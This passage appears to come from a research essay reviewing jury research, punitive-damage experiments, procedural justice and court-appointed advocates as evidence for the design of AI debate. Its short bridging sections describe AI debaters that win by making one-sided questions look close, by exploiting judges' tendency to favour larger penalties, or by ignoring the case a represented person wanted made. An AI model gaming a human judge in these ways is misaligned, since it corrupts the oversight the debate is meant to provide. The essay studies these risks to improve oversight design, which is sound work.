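To explain the mixed cases, Kalven and Zeisel proposed what became known as the liberation hypothesis, which holds that jurors are freer to follow their sense of justice when the evidence is close than when it is clear. Suppose a man punches someone who attacked him in a bar, and witnesses disagree about whether the attacker had already turned to leave. The law allows the punch only if the attack was still going on. Jurors who think nobody should go to prison for hitting back a second too late may come to doubt the witnesses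 who say the attacker had turned. If security footage had clearly shown him turning to leave, the same jurors might have convicted.

Juries and judges disagree more in close cases. In a subset of Kalven and Zeisel's data that Spencer cites, they agreed in 91% of the cases that judges called clear and 59% of those that judges called close. This fits the hypothesis that jurors rely more on their values when the evidence is close, but it would also happen if values played no part, since close evidence is harder to judge. The trial judges were also guessing at the jurors' motives. In the newer study, judges who predicted the jury's verdict were right 81% of the time, compared with the 70% they would have achieved by always predicting a conviction.

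Farrell and Givelber tested the hypothesis with jurors' answers from 289 of the newer trials. After the verdict, jurors had rated how fair they thought the law and the legally correct outcome were, how much they sympathized with the defendant, and how much they worried about what a conviction would do to him or her. The important trials were the 49 in which the jury acquitted and the judge would have convicted.

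The first comparison partly supported Kalven and Zeisel. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 was the most unfair, juries in those 49 trials rated the law and the correct outcome 2.80 on average, compared with 2.22 for juries that convicted with the judge's agreement. But sympathy and worry averaged lower in the 49 trials (2.98) than in the agreed convictions (3.32), contrary to Kalven and Zeisel's account. Farrell and Givelber suggest that jurors who acquit have no reason to worry about the consequences of a conviction.

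The stronger test was whether these feelings mattered most in close cases. When the judge thought a case was close, jurors who found the law unfair were more likely to acquit against the judge's view. When the jurors thought it was close, the only measured factor that made a detectable difference was whether the defendant had a criminal record. Their view of the law and their feelings about the defendant did not. Farrell and Givelber conclude that juries acquit in these cases because they evaluate the evidence differently than judges do, and that sentiment explains little.

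This is weaker evidence against the liberation hypothesis than it first appears. Jurors' dislike of the law in the bar case might lead them to see the evidence as close. Comparing only juries that found their cases close would then hide much of the influence of their values. Farrell and Givelber acknowledge that jurors may not have noticed such an influence. A clean record is also ambiguous, because it gives jurors some reason to doubt that the defendant committed the crime but also a reason to feel that he or she deserves a break.

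Capable AI debaters may make lopsided questions look close, as the partisan law students did. If the hypothesis is even partly right, a judge might then rely on sentiment to decide questions that the full evidence would have mostly settled.

### Lay error or moral correction

Suppose the jury in the bar case is sure the attacker had turned away, but acquits the defendant anyway because it thinks the law of self-defence is too strict. Lawyers call this jury nullification. Whether the jury has made a mistake depends on what its verdict is for.

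The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg describes the jury's aim as "explicitly epistemic", meaning that the jury must find out whether the defendant is guilty. On that view, the jurors have answered a different question from the one the court gave them. They have also treated this man better than others who did the same thing but faced a jury that followed the law.

Jurors' sympathies can be biased as well as inconsistent. When Kalven and Zeisel's trial judges attributed a disagreement with the jury to feelings about the defendant, they reported that jurors sympathized with white defendants, women, and the youngest and oldest defendants, according to Farrell and Givelber. A defendant's race is the same kind of irrelevant influence that the résumé experiment found among employers.

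Leniency can also come at a victim's expense. Edaily's *성범죄자 유리한 국민참여재판…무죄선고 일반 재판의 10배* (2026) reports that acquittals in South Korean sex-crime cases are ten times as common in jury trials as in ordinary ones. Some serving judges want to keep most such cases away from juries. Edaily's *성범죄 피해자에 국민참여재판 거부권 줘야* (2026) presents the argument that professional judges should take on the hard cases and that victims should be able to refuse a jury trial. The tenfold gap doesn't prove that jurors are mistaken, since juries and judges may be hearing different cases. But a jury that acquits a defendant because it distrusts women who report rape is also acting on its values.

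The case for moral correction is that legislators can't foresee every situation, so jurors who have heard all the details may see that a sensible rule has produced a result that almost nobody would defend. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968), which required states to offer jury trials in serious criminal cases. As Farrell and Givelber recount, the Court said that juries protect defendants from government oppression and give them the option of a "common-sense judgment". It cited Kalven and Zeisel for the claim that when juries disagree with the judge, they are usually doing what they exist to do.

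The law itself also requires jurors to make some normative judgments, as the reasonable-person standard did in the tavern case. *Jury* points out that even jurors who scrupulously follow the judge's instructions must use their own standards to apply it. Rutgers' review of *Not Guilty*, a later book by Givelber and Farrell, adds that DNA evidence can't clear defendants whose innocence depends on their state of mind or reasons for acting. When a judge and jury disagree about what was reasonable, the judge's legal training doesn't obviously make the judge right.

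Both readings complicate the accuracy estimates. For Spencer, a "correct" verdict can mean either the one the evidence legally supports or the one an impartial observer who knew all the facts and understood the law would reach. A just verdict may differ from both. In the bar case, the judge could be right about the law while the jury is right about what the man deserves. One of them must be wrong only if both verdicts are meant to answer the same question, and someone has to choose that question. If the question is what justice requires, a jury that judges better could agree with the trial judge less often.

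Researchers could test whether jurors acquit because they object to the law by giving mock juries the same bar fight case with different defendants. Jurors who object to the law should acquit an unpleasant man who hit back a second too late as readily as a likeable one. If verdicts change with the defendant's race or charm, jurors are responding to something that shouldn't matter.

How often juries depart from the law also depends on what the court tells them. American courts accept that juries have the power to nullify the law but not the right to, and courts disagree about whether to tell jurors about this power. *Jury* reports that people become more willing to apply the law less strictly when researchers tell them they have the right to nullify. The designers of an AI debate would face the same choice when writing the debate judge's instructions, because a judge told to apply a rule could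 reach the opposite verdict from one told to do what is fair, even after the same debate.

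## Mock juries setting punitive damages

Some civil juries must answer a question of value with a number. When a defendant has behaved especially badly, American law lets a jury award punitive damages, which the defendant pays on top of compensation as a punishment and a warning to others. Nobody can look up the right amount, and Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, points out that experts are no better than laypeople at turning blame into dollars, so their awards can't serve as a benchmark either. Researchers have instead checked whether different juries treat the same case alike, and whether discussion moves jurors away from the figures they started with.

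### Shared outrage, scattered dollars

In *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) first studied people who did not deliberate. They gave 899 jury-eligible people in Austin, Texas, short accounts of personal injury cases. Participants rated how outrageous the defendant's conduct was from 0 to 6, rated how severely to punish it on a similar scale, and named a sum in dollars with no upper limit.

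A computer then drew random groups of twelve, and the researchers treated each group's median answer as its verdict. Feigenson reports that the ratings of two such "synthetic juries" typically had a correlation between 0.86 and 0.89 across the cases, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for dollar awards was only 0.42. Sunstein (2024) recalls in *The outrage heuristic* that rich and poor, young and old, and Black and white participants gave similar ratings, and that the dollar awards were too noisy to connect to any demographic group.

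Experiments on perception suggest why. When people rate the loudness of a series of tones, different listeners will give each later tone a similar number if the experimenter tells them that the first counts as 10. Without this reference point, which psychologists call a modulus, each listener makes up their own scale. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman quote a volunteer who enjoyed that freedom: "I could just place the tone where it seemed to belong."

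Two juries may agree that a company's conduct deserves a 4 out of 6, yet one awards $500,000 and the other $10 million because they attach different sums to a 4. Reference figures seem to make awards more consistent. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, describes an experiment on compensation in which some mock jurors saw both a low and a high figure. Their awards varied less than those of jurors who saw neither, but were about as large.

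A figure from only one side has a different effect, with higher requests leading to higher awards. In another experiment that Feigenson describes, the plaintiff's lawyer asked some mock jurors for $15 million to $50 million and others, in an identical case, for $50 million to $150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million. No defence lawyer proposed a lower figure. Vidmar cites other studies in which a counter-offer from the defence reduced the effect.

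Feigenson thinks the correlation of 0.42 is better than it looks. The American law school admission test predicts first-year grades about equally well, and few complex judgments are nearly as predictable as the ratings were. Ratings also have an advantage because people choosing among seven numbers will often agree by chance. The real gap between the two scales is probably smaller than the correlations suggest, but Feigenson accepts that the dollar awards varied considerably.

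Panels that agree about outrage can still share a mistake. On one theory of punishment, penalties should be larger when wrongdoers are likely to escape. A company that pays for only half the harm it causes should therefore pay double each time it is caught. In a later experiment that Sunstein describes, people did not give larger awards when they knew that detection was unlikely. An economist concerned with deterrence would call this an error. Feigenson argues that punitive damages also exist for retribution, and if the aim is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, their chance of escaping may not matter.

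### The severity shift

*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) tested whether deliberation would bring the scattered figures closer together. The study assigned 3,048 jury-eligible people in Phoenix, Arizona, to 509 mock juries. Each participant watched an actor narrate one of fifteen personal injury cases and read along with the script. About half then privately rated the punishment the defendant deserved, from 0 (none) to 8 (extremely severe), while the others privately named a sum in punitive damages. Groups of six then had thirty minutes to agree unanimously on a rating or a sum, matching what their members had just given. Everyone then repeated the process with the other scale.

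On the rating scale, juries whose median first rating was 4 or more tended to end above it, and juries with a lower median tended to end below it. In one case, a man nearly drowned on a defectively built yacht. Most jurors were outraged, and discussion made the juries harsher. In another, a shopper fell when an escalator stopped suddenly. Jurors saw this as an accident, and discussion made the juries more lenient.

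Dollar awards generally rose during deliberation, whether they started high or low. This tendency of juries to award more than their median member favoured beforehand is called the severity shift. In the yacht case, the median individual figure was $450,000 and the median jury verdict was $1 million. Feigenson reports that, among juries that awarded anything, 83% went above their median member's first figure and 27% matched or exceeded their highest member's. One jury awarded $15 million after its six members started at $200,000, $300,000, $2 million and, for three of them, $10 million.

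In an earlier analysis of the same juries, Schkade and colleagues reported that 21% awarded at least as much as their highest member had favored, and concluded that deliberation reduced small awards. The published article reversed the conclusion about small awards.

Discussion did not reduce the spread of awards either. In the five cases with middling awards, the median jury verdict was $800,000, but a tenth of the verdicts were $140,000 or less and a tenth were at least $11.2 million, 80 times as much.

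Part of the severity shift is arithmetic, because Sunstein and colleagues measured it from the median of the jurors' initial figures. A jury that merely averaged those figures could therefore appear to have become more severe. Suppose six jurors first favour $0, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $500,000 and $2 million. The median is $150,000, but the mean is $475,000 because one juror wants far more than the others. If the jury settles on $400,000, its award is far above the median but below the mean.

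They recognised this problem, and averaging can't explain the most striking verdicts. An average never exceeds the highest figure in it, and equals that figure only if everyone names the same sum. The jurors who awarded $15 million had started with a mean of about $5.4 million.

### Why arguments for more might win

Group polarization explains the ratings well. Groups tend to end discussion further in the direction their members already leaned. In a group that mostly favours harsh punishment, members will mostly hear arguments for harshness. They also adjust their views to fit what the group seems to think, and learning other people's opinions can have a similar effect even without discussion. Psychologists have found polarization in many settings, though moderated groups in deliberative polls generally avoid it.

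Polarization alone does not explain the dollar awards, because it should have pushed small awards down just as it pushed low ratings down. Sunstein and colleagues propose that deliberation about money has a "rhetorical asymmetry" in which jurors who want a larger sum persuade the others more easily than jurors who want a smaller one. Suppose a jury is considering an award of $200,000 against a large manufacturer. One juror objects that the company earns that much in an hour and won't notice losing it, but might notice losing $2 million. A juror who thinks $200,000 is enough may have no equally vivid reply, and the dollar scale has no upper limit to make $2 million look extreme.

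The main evidence for the asymmetry is that the same people, discussing the same cases, moved in both directions when they rated punishment but mostly upwards when they set awards. This evidence is indirect. Feigenson notes that Sunstein and colleagues did not analyse what the jurors said, so they could not show that arguments for higher awards were winning. Some of the apparent advantage may also come from arithmetic, since one very high figure can pull a compromise up further than one very low figure can pull it down.

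Feigenson offers a more favourable explanation for the shift. Jurors may want to punish a company for different reasons, one because it ignored a warning and another because it lied in a memo. When they share these reasons, each learns of something they had overlooked and reasonably favours a larger award. Schkade and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out that discussion had improved the awards, because they had no independent theory of what the awards should be.

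This explanation fits the severe cases, where ratings and awards both rose, but fits the mild cases poorly. If discussion had convinced jurors that a defendant had behaved worse than they thought, their ratings should have risen too, but low ratings fell. Some jurors apparently came to favour a lighter punishment when rating it and a heavier one when setting an award. The comparison is rough, since cases with low ratings did not always have low awards, but it is the best reason to suspect that something other than the merits influenced the jurors.

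### Thirteen-sentence trials

Vidmar attributes the shift towards larger awards to the case materials. In the sample case that Sunstein and colleagues published, a child swallowed medicine from a bottle with a supposedly childproof cap and suffered permanent respiratory damage. The whole case was thirteen sentences long, and only two of them gave the defence. It mentioned the caps' high failure rate, an internal memo that played down the risk, and a warning from the US Food and Drug Administration. A summary like this gives jurors far more arguments for punishment than against it, which is the condition under which groups polarize towards severity. Vidmar suggests that a balanced trial might have produced no shift, or a shift towards smaller awards.

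A more realistic experiment supports this suspicion. Stephan Landsman, Shari Diamond, Michael Saks and others filmed a two-and-a-half-hour mock trial with professional actors as the lawyers and judge. The defendants had concealed the deadly effects of the metal beryllium. Saks told Vidmar that when a single trial covered all the issues, deliberating juries could be expected to award less than individuals who did not deliberate. The juries' awards also varied much less than their members' first figures. However, Feigenson cites an experiment by Diamond and Jonathan Casper in which jury awards exceeded the mean of members' first figures, so the arithmetic of medians could not explain the increase.

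One-sided summaries can't explain all the results of the Phoenix experiment, because jurors became more lenient in some cases, such as the escalator accident. But the beryllium trial makes it risky to assume that the severity shift occurs in real courtrooms, where a defence lawyer argues for a smaller award and jurors hear far more evidence.

### Real awards and Exxon's money

Courts do not record the figures jurors favour before discussion, so data on real awards can't directly show how discussion changes them. Trial judges who decide alone provide a rough comparison, because juries should punish more heavily than judges if discussion greatly inflates awards. *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages*, by Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues, analysed thousands of trials from surveys covering 1992, 1996 and 2001. It found that judges and juries awarded punitive damages in about the same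 ratio to compensation.

Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*, examined the largest awards and reached a different conclusion. They found 63 punitive awards of $100 million or more. Juries had made 95% of them, and the size of these jury awards had no significant correlation with compensation. In the 1996 survey, which both teams used, they also found that juries awarded punitive damages more often than judges and set them higher. Judges and juries may behave similarly in typical cases while juries make nearly all the largest awards. But juries may hear different cases from judges, so neither comparison isolates the effect of deliberation.

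Vidmar's data on 270 Florida cases suggest another reason for enormous awards. In six of the twenty largest, the defendant had no lawyer, so the jury may have heard little argument for a smaller sum. At least half of those twenty awards led to a reduced payment or none at all. Across all 270 cases, the median punitive award was only 0.7 times the compensation.

Exxon partly funded the mock-jury research while it was appealing a punitive award of about $5 billion over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Schkade and colleagues disclosed the funding and said the company was not responsible for their conclusions. When the dispute reached the US Supreme Court in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), Justice David Souter cited *Deliberating about Dollars* and related studies in a footnote to his majority opinion, but declined to rely on them because Exxon had helped pay for them. The Court nonetheless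 described the "stark unpredictability" of punitive awards, according to ABA Journal's *Souter's 'Great Mystery Footnote' Disses Exxon-Funded Research*.

Epstein and Clarke (2010), in *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping*, argue that courts should judge research by its reliability, validity and transparency, and not solely by who paid for it. By those standards, the thirteen-sentence trial is a stronger reason for doubt than the funding. A sponsor can still shape a body of research by choosing which studies to support, a possibility that Vidmar raises but leaves for others to investigate.

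### When one side is easier to argue

Irving and colleagues hope that lies are harder to tell than to refute. Even if they are right, a rhetorical asymmetry could still favor larger fines, because a debater can argue for one without saying anything false. If debate judges find arguments for more punishment easier to accept, training will reward the system that makes them, regardless of what the defendant deserves.

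Debate guarantees an opponent, which makes it more like the beryllium trial than the Phoenix experiment. The opponent could propose a lower figure and point out that the arguments for a larger fine don't set an upper limit. Researchers could test whether this is enough by asking some judges to rate the seriousness of an offence and others to set the fine, before and after the same debate. If the seriousness ratings fell after the debate but the fines rose, the merits of the case would probably not explain the increase.

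AI debate usually ends with a choice between two answers, but this may not avoid the problem of an unbounded scale, because in the original game the debaters propose the answers themselves. In the model by Froeb and colleagues, exaggeration is risky only if the judge can tell a reasonable claim from an inflated one. A judge with no idea whether $5 million or $50 million is a normal punishment would do little to discourage exaggeration.

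Schkade and colleagues suggested that juries could rate the deserved punishment on a bounded scale, and that the rating could then be the basis for a dollar award. An AI debate about a penalty could work the same way, and its judges would probably agree more often than if they chose dollar amounts directly. Someone would still have to decide how to convert the ratings into dollars.

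## Why losers accept verdicts from adversary procedures

Courts need most losing parties to abide by the verdict without being forced to. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who ran the tavern-fight experiment, thought adversary procedure helped with this regardless of how accurate its verdicts were, because people who had the chance to make their own case may think the trial was fair even if they lose.

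### Control over the case and control over the outcome

Thibaut and Walker compared procedures by who controls what. Process control is the parties' control over the evidence and argument that reach the decision-maker. Decision control is control over the result. MacCoun applies the distinction to four idealised procedures:

| Procedure | Who controls evidence and argument | Who controls the outcome |
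|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The parties | The parties |
| Mediation | The parties, who give up some control to the mediator | The parties |
| Adversary trial | The parties | The judge or jury |
| Inquisitorial trial | The court | The court |

When two parties want incompatible things, they may never agree, so each has a reason to let an outsider decide. They can then influence the result only through process control. A tenant suing for the return of a deposit, for example, can choose which photographs of the flat to show the judge. On Thibaut and Walker's account, adversary procedure feels fair because it leaves such choices to the parties.

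Thibaut and Walker recommended adversary procedure only for some disputes. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* sets out the theory they published in 1978. In a "cognitive conflict", such as a scientific question, everyone gains from the correct answer, and a neutral investigator with full control is the most likely to find it. In a "conflict of interest", one party's gain is the other's loss, and the two will not agree that any solution is correct. Thibaut and Walker put lawsuits in this class and recommended adversary procedure for them. Crombag attributes a stronger claim to them, that adversary procedure is also better at establishing facts.

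### How students rated the procedures

Diamond and Zeisel describe an experiment by Thibaut and Walker in which students were accused of business espionage. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and left the rest uncertain. Each student went through an adversary or an inquisitorial trial and was found guilty or not guilty. Both the accused and the observers preferred the adversary trial. Sevier reports that Thibaut and Walker found that people generally preferred adversary procedure even after allowing for the outcome, so the preference did not come only from winners.

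Another experiment tested three features of adversary trials separately: having two lawyers instead of one, having each lawyer side with a client, and letting the client choose the lawyer. Each feature raised participants' satisfaction by about the same amount, but only having two lawyers made a difference for observers. The experimenters also compared active judges with passive ones, expecting participants to feel less in control when the judge was active. The judge's role had no effect on how just the trial seemed, which is hard to explain with a theory based on control.

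Students with weak cases had a further reason to like adversary procedure. *Procedure* (LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, 1976) describes an earlier study in which people preferred adversary procedure whether or not the evidence favoured them, but those with the weaker evidence preferred it more strongly. Two partisan lawyers can make a lopsided case look closer than it is, so some of the losers' approval may come from this distortion in their favour. But people who did not yet know which side the evidence would favour also preferred procedures that they thought helped the weaker party, so they apparently considered that help fair.

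The preference for adversary trials is not universal. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany all chose adversary procedure when they had four options. But when LaTour and colleagues offered twelve options to 128 students in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and 128 in Hamburg, only the Americans liked adversary procedure best. The Germans preferred mediation in which each side had a representative, and liked a court-run investigation under an active judge least. Both groups wanted the party with the stronger evidence to have a good chance to present it, but only the Americans generally wanted an outsider to decide.

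### Litigants with something at stake

Students in a laboratory lose very little, so evidence from real disputes matters more. In the 1980s, New Jersey tried to reduce its courts' workload by requiring people in smaller car-accident suits to attend a quick arbitration hearing. Either side could reject the result and go to trial. MacCoun, who helped evaluate the programme, reports that cases took longer to finish. Few would have reached trial anyway, and the hearings mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92% of cases to 45%. Litigants' most common reason for wanting a hearing was to tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning or saving money.

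Litigants who reject an arbitrator's award face the cost of a trial, so their decisions are stronger evidence of acceptance than what they say about fairness. In a study of arbitration in US federal courts, litigants' decisions to accept an award were more closely associated with how fair they thought the procedure was than with the size of the award. The standardised coefficients, which put the two associations on a common scale, were 0.47 and 0.20. MacCoun cautions against reading too much into such comparisons, partly because researchers may measure one predictor more accurately than the other.

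The most direct evidence about losers comes from a review, cited by MacCoun, of 45 studies, most of them set outside court. Fair treatment typically made more difference to people who rated their outcomes poorly than to people who rated them well. In some workplace studies, however, fair procedures better predicted employees' attitudes to their supervisors, while fair outcomes better predicted their satisfaction with pay. A losing litigant might likewise respect the court and still resent the verdict.

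*The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience* reports that the outcomes of defendants' cases explained nothing about their attitudes to courts and judges beyond what their views of the cases' fairness explained. But this measure of fairness covered the outcome as well as the procedure, so a harsh sentence could still have damaged defendants' attitudes by making the whole case seem unfair.

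*The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) found that litigants' ratings of adversary procedure, on both truth and justice, depended heavily on the outcome of the dispute, while their ratings of inquisitorial procedure did not. Adversary procedure may therefore get better ratings on average and still produce a larger gap between winners' and losers' ratings.

Felt fairness may also affect whether people obey the law after they leave court. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed the same people in the Chicago area more than once. Their views of how fair the police and courts were predicted their later compliance with the law better than their early compliance predicted their later views. This suggests that felt fairness encourages obedience, and not just that law-abiding people think well of the authorities. But the evidence is correlational, and it concerns the police and courts in general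 rather than people who had lost an adversary trial.

A later study of Californians by Tyler and Yuen Huo suggests that it is easier to change what people say they accept than what they do. Trust in the authority had a coefficient of 0.46 with acceptance of a decision by the police or courts, and fair treatment had one of 0.32. For compliance, the coefficients were only 0.12 and 0.06. Tyler and Huo attribute the difference to fear of punishment, which can make people comply whatever they think of the decision.

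### Why having a say feels fair

In Thibaut and Walker's instrumental explanation, people want to speak because speaking may get them a better result. Tyler and Allan Lind proposed that people also treat a procedure as information about their standing in the group. A judge who listens politely to the tenant treats the tenant as someone who counts. On this relational view, people value having a say even when it doesn't change the result, and they also value signs that the authority is neutral and trustworthy.

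In 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested the two explanations by varying whether and when students could comment on the workload an experimenter set them for a task. One group had no chance to comment. A second group heard a demanding provisional schedule, gave their opinions, and then received a schedule closer to what they wanted. The experimenter told a third group that the schedule was final, invited comments, listened, and then repeated the original decision.

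The students who commented before the decision thought the procedure fairest. But those who commented afterward still rated the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did, although their comments could not have affected the result. This is hard to explain if people value speaking only for what it gets them. The advantage of speaking before the decision is harder to interpret because, as MacCoun describes the experiment, those students also received a better schedule, which may have improved their ratings.

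The students who spoke too late also felt more in control than the silent ones, even though the experimenter had told them the decision was final. So a defender of Thibaut and Walker could argue that these students valued influence and overestimated how much they had. Other evidence fits the relational view better. In a survey of union members, those who thought a supervisor's procedures were fair were generally more willing to accept the supervisor's decisions. The exception was members who identified strongly with a minority group and weakly with American society. A supervisor's courtesy may mean less to someone who doesn't care about belonging to the supervisor's group.

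### Fairness against truth

In a 2020 article, Sevier tested whether the public shares Thibaut and Walker's view that each procedure has its own strength. In one experiment, 198 people read about a woman who sued a drug company after its antibiotic apparently made her ill. Half read that the parties called and cross-examined the witnesses, while the others read that the judge did nearly all the questioning. All of them then rated the procedure they had read about out of 7.

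| Average rating | Adversary | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the truth | 4.62 | 5.13 |
| Doing justice | 5.08 | 3.67 |
| Legitimacy | 4.97 | 4.98 |

Participants found witnesses more credible when the judge called them, which helped to explain why they rated inquisitorial procedure higher for truth. Adversary procedure seemed to give the parties more control and respect, which helped to explain its higher rating for justice. These advantages offset each other, so participants regarded the two procedures as equally legitimate.

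In another experiment, 339 Americans chose a procedure for a case in which a car had hit a child. When the dispute was about who had been driving, 55% chose inquisitorial procedure, though the average strength of preference was indistinguishable from neutral. When the driver admitted hitting the child and the dispute was about whether he had been as careful as an ordinary person would be, 67% chose adversary procedure. Whether he was careful enough is closer to a normative judgment, so people may be most willing to accept adversary argument on questions of value.

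These ratings don't show which procedure is better at finding the truth. The participants read short descriptions, and the inquisitorial version gave the parties almost no chance to question witnesses, although continental courts allow them to. The ratings do show that people can see one procedure as fairer and another as more accurate, so a court could make its procedure more popular with litigants while making it look less likely to reach the right answer.

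### When acceptance misleads

MacCoun describes a judge who used the appearance of a hearing to secure a settlement. The lawyers in an injury case had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that the client would refuse because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, led her into an empty courtroom, seated her in the witness chair and listened to her story. She then accepted. The settlement may have been a good one, but the same performance could have persuaded her to accept a bad one.

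MacCoun worries about hearings used in this way. People with little power would be especially at risk, because they have the most bad results to accept. Bowers and Robinson (2012), in *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice*, distinguish between the legitimacy that criminal courts gain through fair procedures and the moral credibility they gain when punishments match the public's sense of justice. Where the two conflict, Bowers and Robinson put moral credibility first.

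This priority is harder to apply when nobody can show which result is just. Suppose two managers disagree about whether to interview Eve, the job applicant who had cared for a parent. If neither can be shown to be right, a decision they can both accept has an advantage over one they will keep disputing. *Procedural Justice* (2004) adds that people have good reason to object when a decision deprives them of liberty or property without letting them participate meaningfully. The objection does not rest entirely on accuracy or cost.

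That defence doesn't cover the students who spoke after the decision or the woman in the empty courtroom, because nothing they said could have affected the outcome. MacCoun suggests that researchers can detect such cases by comparing how much influence people think they had with how much they really had. Researchers can do this without first deciding which outcomes are just.

Losers may also be least willing to accept a verdict when the moral disagreement is deep. In studies by the psychologist Linda Skitka, people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction was unfair no matter how fair the trial had been. When decisions by the Supreme Court or a legislature threatened people's deeply held moral beliefs, those beliefs predicted acceptance better than the perceived fairness of the procedure did. A well-run debate about abortion may therefore do little to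 help someone accept a verdict they are certain is wrong.

### Whose side of the story AI debaters tell

In AI debate, the debaters have process control. A system arguing that the employer should interview Eve might win by presenting her as deserving sympathy, when she would rather have argued that running a household with a sick parent taught her to manage under pressure. Training rewards the system for winning, whether or not it makes the case she would have made.

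People don't need to speak for themselves to feel heard. *How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures*, a survey of 413 people with civil cases in three American states, found that they particularly liked procedures in which a lawyer spoke for them. But lawyers take instructions from their clients. In Thibaut and Walker's experiment, participants were more satisfied when the lawyer was on their side and they had chosen the lawyer themselves, while observers cared only that there were two lawyers. So someone who can't choose or instruct the AI system arguing their side might find a debate between two systems unfair, even if onlookers find it fair.

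The employer could let Eve choose a debater and tell it what to argue. She might then accept a rejection more readily. But if the debater ignored her instructions or the debate judge gave them no weight, she would be in the same position as the students who commented too late. This is easier to check in an AI debate than in a trial, because the employer could run the debate many times with her instructions and many times without them, and compare the verdicts.

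## Court-appointed advocates for positions no party defends

Adversary procedure needs two sides that are willing to argue, but sometimes one side gives up its position before a case reaches the US Supreme Court. Suppose a prisoner challenges a sentence, and the government, which persuaded a lower court to uphold it, now admits that the prisoner is right, leaving nobody to defend the lower court's ruling. The justices could accept the government's admission and reverse the ruling, but they often invite an outside lawyer to defend it as an *amicus curiae*, or "friend of the court". The lawyer has no client and is unpaid.

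Court-appointed advocates resemble AI debaters because someone else decides which side they argue. Their record offers some evidence on whether assigned arguments help a decision-maker. Psychologists have also directly compared assigned dissenters with sincere ones.

### Four abandoned positions

In *Dickerson v. United States* (2000), neither party defended the act of Congress at issue. The Court had ruled in *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) that police must warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody. Congress responded with a law that let prosecutors use voluntary confessions even without the warnings. A federal appeals court applied this law against Charles Dickerson, but the government agreed with him that a statute could not override a constitutional ruling (Morrison, 2021, *To Decide or Not to Decide, That is the Question*).

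The Court appointed Paul Cassell, a law professor who had criticised *Miranda* for years, and ruled against him 7–2. The majority agreed with him that victims of police abuse had more legal remedies than in 1966, but found that these remedies and the new law together did not protect suspects well enough.

*Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) concerned a rule that the president could remove the bureau's director only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The bureau defended the rule in the lower courts, but the government later agreed with the law firm challenging it. The Supreme Court appointed Paul Clement, a former head of the government's Supreme Court legal team, to defend the rule. He urged the justices not to decide whether the rule was constitutional, and suggested that they could save it by reading the grounds for removal broadly. The majority considered and rejected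 that suggestion, and the Court struck down the rule 5–4.

The Supreme Court case *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025) concerned Richard Glossip, whom a jury had sentenced to death for paying Justin Sneed to kill a hotel owner. Sneed's testimony was the only direct evidence of the plot. Oklahoma's attorney general concluded that prosecutors had knowingly let Sneed testify falsely about his psychiatric treatment, and supported Glossip's request for a new trial. The state's highest criminal court denied the request, calling the attorney general's concession "not based in law or fact".

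The justices appointed Christopher Michel to defend that refusal. He argued that they had no jurisdiction because the state court had relied on a state rule limiting repeated petitions. Six of the eight participating justices disagreed. The majority reasoned that the state court had applied its rule only after rejecting the attorney general's concession, and that this rejection depended on federal law. It also cited a list of 298 earlier cases in which Oklahoma had confessed error, all of which ended in relief for the defendant. Glossip won a new trial. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with Michel about jurisdiction.

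The most recent example is the Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), on limits to what political parties can spend in coordination with their candidates. When the government stopped defending the limits, the Court appointed Roman Martinez to defend them. Martinez argued that the case was moot, partly because the government would presumably no longer enforce the limits. The Court replied that private parties could still sue, and struck down the limits 6–3.

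The justices answered the appointed lawyers' arguments in these opinions, but the opinions don't show that the lawyers changed any votes. Others often made the same arguments. Democratic Party committees defended the spending limits alongside Martinez. In Glossip's case, the legal foundation CJLF, which represented the victim's family, says its brief suggested the jurisdiction question and Thomas's dissent follows its argument. The docket published as Justia's *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2024) shows the Court added that question four days before it appointed Michel.

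The appointed lawyer is more likely to have influenced the result in *Beckles v. United States* (2017). The defendant and the government agreed that the constitutional ban on vague laws applied to federal sentencing guidelines. The appointed lawyer argued that it did not, and the Court sided with him.

Clement, Michel and Martinez all gave the justices reasons not to decide the case. An AI debate that restricts each system to one of two answers excludes such arguments, although the best response to some questions of value may be that nobody should settle them yet.

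### Who gets appointed, and how often they win

In *Should the Supreme Court Stop Inviting Amici Curiae* (2011), Goldman counted 43 appointments since 1954, about two in every three terms. The law professor Katherine Shaw later identified 59 appointed lawyers in *Friends of the Court* (2016). Nineteen of the appointments in Shaw's study came in the last decade it covered, according to Liptak's *When Appointing Friends of the Court, Justices Are Friendliest Toward White Men* (2016). Not all appointments involved an abandoned position, and Morrison lists 25 cases in which the Court appointed someone for another reason, such as a party failing to appear.

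The Court has no rules for choosing these lawyers. Of the last 26 in Shaw's study, 25 had clerked for Supreme Court justices. About 10% of all the appointees were women, and about 5% appeared to be Black or Hispanic. Shaw compares the system to patronage, because one appearance before the Court can make a young lawyer's career. The narrow pool could also weaken the arguments, since lawyers with similar training may overlook the same points. Two copies of the same AI model could also overlook the same points.

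Empirical SCOTUS's *The Invitation List* (2018) used a narrower search that found 51 invitations. It reports that appointed lawyers defending a lower court's decision lost far more often than they won, and that the majority averaged seven justices. But these lawyers are at a disadvantage because the party that won in the lower court has often given up on the ruling they must defend. A fair test of their usefulness would compare them with ordinary lawyers defending equally weak rulings.

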